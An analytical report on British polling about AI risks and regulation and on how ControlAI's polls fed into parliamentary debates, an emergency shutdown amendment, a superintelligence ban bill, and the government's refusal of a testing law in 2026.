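In the week of the Bletchley Park summit, about a fortnight after ControlAI's first poll, YouGov published a poll on what comes to mind when people think about AI. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% thought first of risks to humanity's survival and 50% of everyday matters such as jobs and society. ControlAI had just found 74% in favour of preventing a rapid rise to superhuman AI. If both samples represented the same public, at least 56% of adults supported that policy but did not think first of extinction.

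Few people name AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction, but many accept that it could be catastrophic when a survey raises the possibility. *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) reports a survey in which respondents wrote down, in their own words, the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next hundred years. About 9% named AI, and 10% named natural disasters. When Public First asked about superintelligence by name, 24% put the chance that it would cause human extinction within a century above one in ten, compared with 14% for an asteroid and 34% for climate change. About 38% thought a superintelligence would actively try to destroy civilisation.

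Verian's respondents rated a list of more ordinary concerns, and these are the shares who were very concerned about each.

| Concern | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| AI spreading misinformation | 46% |
| People using AI irresponsibly | 40% |
| AI replacing human judgment in critical decisions | 40% |
| Companies using AI to replace workers | 38% |
| People becoming dependent on AI | 38% |
| Ability to identify AI-generated content | 22% |
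| Accuracy of AI results | 21% |
| Fair and impartial recommendations | 17% |

Verian's figures suggest that people worry more about how other people will use AI than about whether its answers are right. Verian's list did not include extinction or superintelligence, so the figures don't show how these rank against the listed concerns.

In 2026 YouGov also used an AI to conduct open-ended interviews. It reports that 32% of the UK residents interviewed raised misuse and online harms, including fraud, scams and deepfakes, and 26% raised ethics, fairness and social impact. YouGov sells this interviewing service and was partly promoting it. Deepfakes were the strongest worry in Diffusion's survey as well, with 51% extremely concerned and another 26% very concerned. Diffusion also asked about some catastrophes, and a third or more were extremely concerned about nuclear risk. But people tended to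 see AI control of nuclear weapons and AI-made biological weapons as frightening but unlikely, while they saw the loss of privacy and of low-paid jobs as worrying and likely.

Jobs have had the most attention in 2026. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a survey the pollster Opinium ran from 16 to 22 April. Seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created. Half thought the effects would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest.

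These findings fit ControlAI's own results, in which the most popular proposal in 2023 was the ban on deepfakes. People can also worry mainly about fraud and still want a regulator for superintelligence, without contradiction. But the narrow law Miotti has called for, covering only the most powerful models, would do little about fake images or call-centre jobs, so voters who support regulation because of those things might feel that Parliament had passed the wrong bill.

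### How much does AI matter to voters?

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their position on it. AI's salience is very low. When Diffusion asked voters about their most important issues in December 2025, a low single-digit percentage named AI, compared with 29% for the cost of living, 23% for immigration, 17% for the NHS and 11% for jobs.

Diffusion argues that this understates AI's importance, because AI already affects what people pay for insurance and whether an employer reads their job application. The argument has some merit, especially on jobs. But a voter who is angry about insurance premiums does not necessarily want frontier developers to be licensed, and it takes a lot of campaigning to turn that anger into support for licensing.

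The public gives the issue low priority and also knows little about it. In the same survey, 54% had no opinion of the AI Security Institute. Eleven months earlier, ControlAI had found 74% support for turning it into a regulator. If opinion was much the same in both months, at least 28% of the public (74 plus 54, minus 100) supported giving legal powers to a body about which they had no opinion. They probably supported the idea of a regulator and assumed the Institute was a suitable body, since independent regulators had the highest net favourability of any institution Diffusion tested, at +26 points. People have less faith in ministers, since 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI.

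### Has opinion changed since January 2025?

People have probably become more worried about AI, but it is hard to show that they have become keener on regulation. The best repeated question comes from the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, whose surveys found that the share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022/23 to 72% in 2024. Both surveys came before ControlAI's second poll.

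Diffusion presents the 62% and the 72% as part of a longer rising trend, along with the Ada Lovelace Institute's 89% from September 2025 and its own 85% from December. Only the 62% and the 72% come from the same question. The 89% is about delaying products, and the 85% is about whether the UK needs stronger laws. If the trend started with ControlAI's 87% in January 2025 instead, it would be almost flat.

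Measures of worry are somewhat better evidence. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The same month, Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain in the tenth edition of a survey series, although technology is a wider subject than AI. In 2024, Public First had found people moderately more likely to expect good than harm from AI. By April 2026, according to King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), the public was more negative than positive, with many undecided. Different pollsters asked different questions, but the change is in the same direction.

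Earlier warnings seem to have changed what Britons thought might cause human extinction, without making them think extinction more likely. In 2023, soon after AI researchers and executives warned publicly about extinction, YouGov found that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by 10 points in a year. Support for government contingency plans against threats from robots and AI rose by 20 points, to 64%. AI still ranked well below nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%), and people were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

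Meanwhile, people are using AI more. In December 2025, 43% of Verian's respondents used it at least a few times a week, and by October 2026 half of Britons used it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Their concerns centred on privacy and trust. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026).

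## What have lawmakers and ministers done with the results?

More than a hundred lawmakers have signed ControlAI's statement, but hardly any seem to have quoted its polls. In two debates on advanced AI in January 2026, members of the House of Lords cited scientists, technology executives and the head of MI5, the domestic security service, but no polls of the public. The government still hasn't introduced the bill that Labour promised in 2024, and in December 2026 the business secretary rejected a legal duty to test models before release, which 82% of ControlAI's respondents had supported.

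### Labour's promise

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By February 2025, Perrigo reported, the government had repeatedly put off its bill while trying to restore economic growth. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was talking about AI mainly as a way to achieve that growth.

Ministers were no more forthcoming a year later. According to the official record of debates, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), Lord Leong told peers on the government's behalf that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, by existing regulators in their own sectors. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave "a free pass" to the developers of general-purpose AI. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate,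 and that he personally doubted whether one bill could cover everything. But Labour had promised rules only for a handful of companies, so his doubt was a weak reason for the delay.

Later that month a minister told peers that a consultation would come before any legislation, according to Westminster Brief, a website that publishes parliamentary debates. The government had not yet started the consultation.

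### The statement and the "narrow" bill

ControlAI released the January 2025 poll on 6 February, a few days before world leaders met for an AI summit in Paris. Sixteen lawmakers from both major parties signed the accompanying statement. They described superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and asked for binding regulation, but not a ban.

Miotti told Perrigo that the government was sidelining its promises for "the shiny attraction of growth", and that the public wanted it to keep them. He argued that it could do so without harming the economy, because rules covering only the most powerful models would avoid the burdens of the European Union's much broader AI Act.

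The poll supports part of this, since respondents favoured several measures that would need a law, including Labour's own plan to turn AISI into a regulator. But none of the published results show that people knew about the pledges or minded the delay. So few voters named AI as their most important issue that ministers could reasonably expect to lose few votes by waiting.

### Did the polls win signatures?

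By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories. lgonza counts 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. That means about 7% of MPs had signed. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July, so recruitment may have slowed.

lgonza attributes most of the signatures to private briefings. ControlAI started contacting parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing connections, and held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign when they met its staff, about 48.5% went on to sign. The assessment doesn't mention ControlAI's polls at all. This is weak evidence that they didn't matter, because it covers only parliamentary outreach and recommends more funding for it, and its authors work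 with ControlAI.

ControlAI collected 16 signatures in the two months or so before it published the poll in February 2025, or about eight a month. It collected the other 109 over the next fifteen months, at about seven a month. If the poll had persuaded many lawmakers, the rate should have risen. But the most sympathetic politicians probably signed first, so the rate might have fallen further without the poll.

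The briefings don't account for all the signatures either. If ControlAI held exactly 160 meetings, each with a different politician who had not yet signed, a conversion rate of 48.5% would have produced 78 signatures. The other 47 would have come from people who signed without a meeting or before theirs began. lgonza estimates that emails from the public produced five to ten of those. The source of the rest is unclear, and the polls may have helped with some. ControlAI may also have held more than 160 meetings, which would leave fewer signatures to explain.

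lgonza treats public opinion as an advantage when describing another campaign. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, and lgonza notes that YouGov had found 61% support for a referendum before it began. ControlAI also had favourable polling before it approached Parliament, since its 2023 poll had found 60% support for a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI. Yet lgonza says ControlAI started with little public recognition of superintelligence and little public pressure. The difference is probably that many voters already cared about Europe, whereas those who supported the AI treaty had mostly not asked for one.

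The polls may still have helped in ways that these numbers don't measure. An MP who already finds the argument convincing may want reassurance that voters won't think it eccentric, and a result of 87% provides that. Nobody seems to have asked the signatories whether the polls influenced them.

### What speakers quoted

ControlAI helped speakers in both Lords debates. Lord Fairfax, the Conservative who opened the first on 8 January 2026, thanked it for helping him prepare his speech, and Baroness Ritchie of Labour credited its policy advisers with "helpful briefings". Lord Hunt, also of Labour, opened the second on 29 January and thanked ControlAI for its support.

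The speakers cited plenty of evidence from experts but no opinion polls. Several quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Lord Strasburger cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers about the risk of human extinction. Clement-Jones listed ControlAI's proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). YouGov had asked about versions of all three, but he gave none of the percentages. Baroness Foster came closest to citing public opinion when she mentioned an international statement against superintelligence with more than 100,000 signatures, though that number shows only the support of the people who signed.

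Peers may have had little use for the polls because they were mostly arguing about whether a moratorium would work, which can't be determined by polling the British public. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, since the United States under Donald Trump would probably obstruct it. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would carry on building superintelligence while Britain held back.

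Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, but wanted the government to consult on legally requiring companies to submit their models for testing. Similarly, far more respondents in ControlAI's polling supported testing than supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

MPs have cited other polls. In a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, which ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers they must respond to "the public demand for regulation". Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) shows that she supported this with the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes' finding that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if it was "properly regulated". She quoted the number correctly, and "properly" only slightly embellishes a question about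 laws and regulation. But the question measured whether regulation would reassure people, not whether they wanted it, so several of ControlAI's figures would have supported her point better.

In the same debate, Shockat Adam, an independent MP, said that four in five Americans had supported a Californian AI safety bill that failed after intense lobbying. He gave no source. Ahmed, a journalist, wrote that "public support is high" without giving a figure or saying what the public supported.

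Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who has done most to turn ControlAI's proposals into legislation, urged the government to deliver "the promise we made to the British public" in a 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. That argument doesn't need a poll, because it applies even if most voters have forgotten the promise.

### From regulation to a ban

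On 18 March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. He had drafted it with ControlAI's help. lgonza explains that it would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* adds that it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

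None of ControlAI's published poll results cover an emergency shutdown power. The closest is probably a 2023 result in which 70% said that government should be able to forbid the release of a model, but stopping a release is a milder step than switching off a data centre that hospitals and banks may be using.

Sobel introduced a more ambitious measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, written by ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can evade or overpower the responsible human authorities. It would also require monitoring and restriction of the precursors to such systems, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. A ControlAI draft, *Artificial Superintelligence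 Security Bill*, covers the development, deployment and operation of these systems.

The signatories of the 2025 statement had asked only for binding regulation, so with this bill the campaign moved towards the kind of measure that had the least support in its poll. The 60% who favoured banning smarter-than-human AI were not asked about this bill. Its definition depends on whether an AI could escape control rather than how clever it is, so it is closer to the question about AI that can break out of its environment, where support was 75%, but YouGov does not appear to have mentioned prison. The bill would be narrow in Miotti's sense if the precursors were few and obscure, and much broader if they included the models that companies sell today.

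The bill is unlikely to become law. Backbench MPs can introduce private members' bills, but the government controls most debating time, and a bill without enough time usually fails at its second reading, the first debate on its principles. Every government bill since 1986 has passed that stage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. In spring 2026, the page listed 136 private members' bills of one common type that had not begun the process and only one that had reached committee. MPs often introduce such bills to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

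The government did respond to this one. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support a ban but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

### The government under Andy Burnham

By the end of July 2026, Andy Burnham had become prime minister and appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, told Ahmed that the appointment was significant. Sobel wrote for PoliticsHome that the government should go further and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to promote AI safety and regulation. However, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to cover.

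Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. On 18 November the Commons business committee called for legislation in its report *Guardrails for growth*. Soon afterwards Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said that testing AI before release should become the norm.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it made independent testing a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He added that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament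 could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds said the government understood the demand for clear action on AI safety, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). This is about as close as a minister has come to responding to the polls, though he doesn't seem to have mentioned one.

His warning covers two kinds of access. The first is whether British people and businesses can buy the newest models. The European Union already imposes legal duties on developers of powerful models, and the main American companies still sell there, although they have launched some products later than elsewhere. A company would lose less by leaving Britain, a smaller market, but delays seem more likely than a complete withdrawal.

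The second is AISI's early access to American models. Constantin reports that officials fear a new regulator would put this access at risk. This fear is more plausible, because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. A law could give AISI the right to test any model before it is sold in Britain, but a company could avoid the test by releasing the model elsewhere first, and AISI would then get access later than it does now.

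YouGov probably didn't put either cost to ControlAI's respondents, although only the missing data tables could confirm that.

Half of Britons now use AI every week, and some respondents might have answered differently if they had heard Reynolds's warning that a law might deprive them of the best of it. Even the 89% who put safety before speed in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll had accepted only a delay, not going without the newest models altogether, though a delay is probably the likelier result of a testing law.
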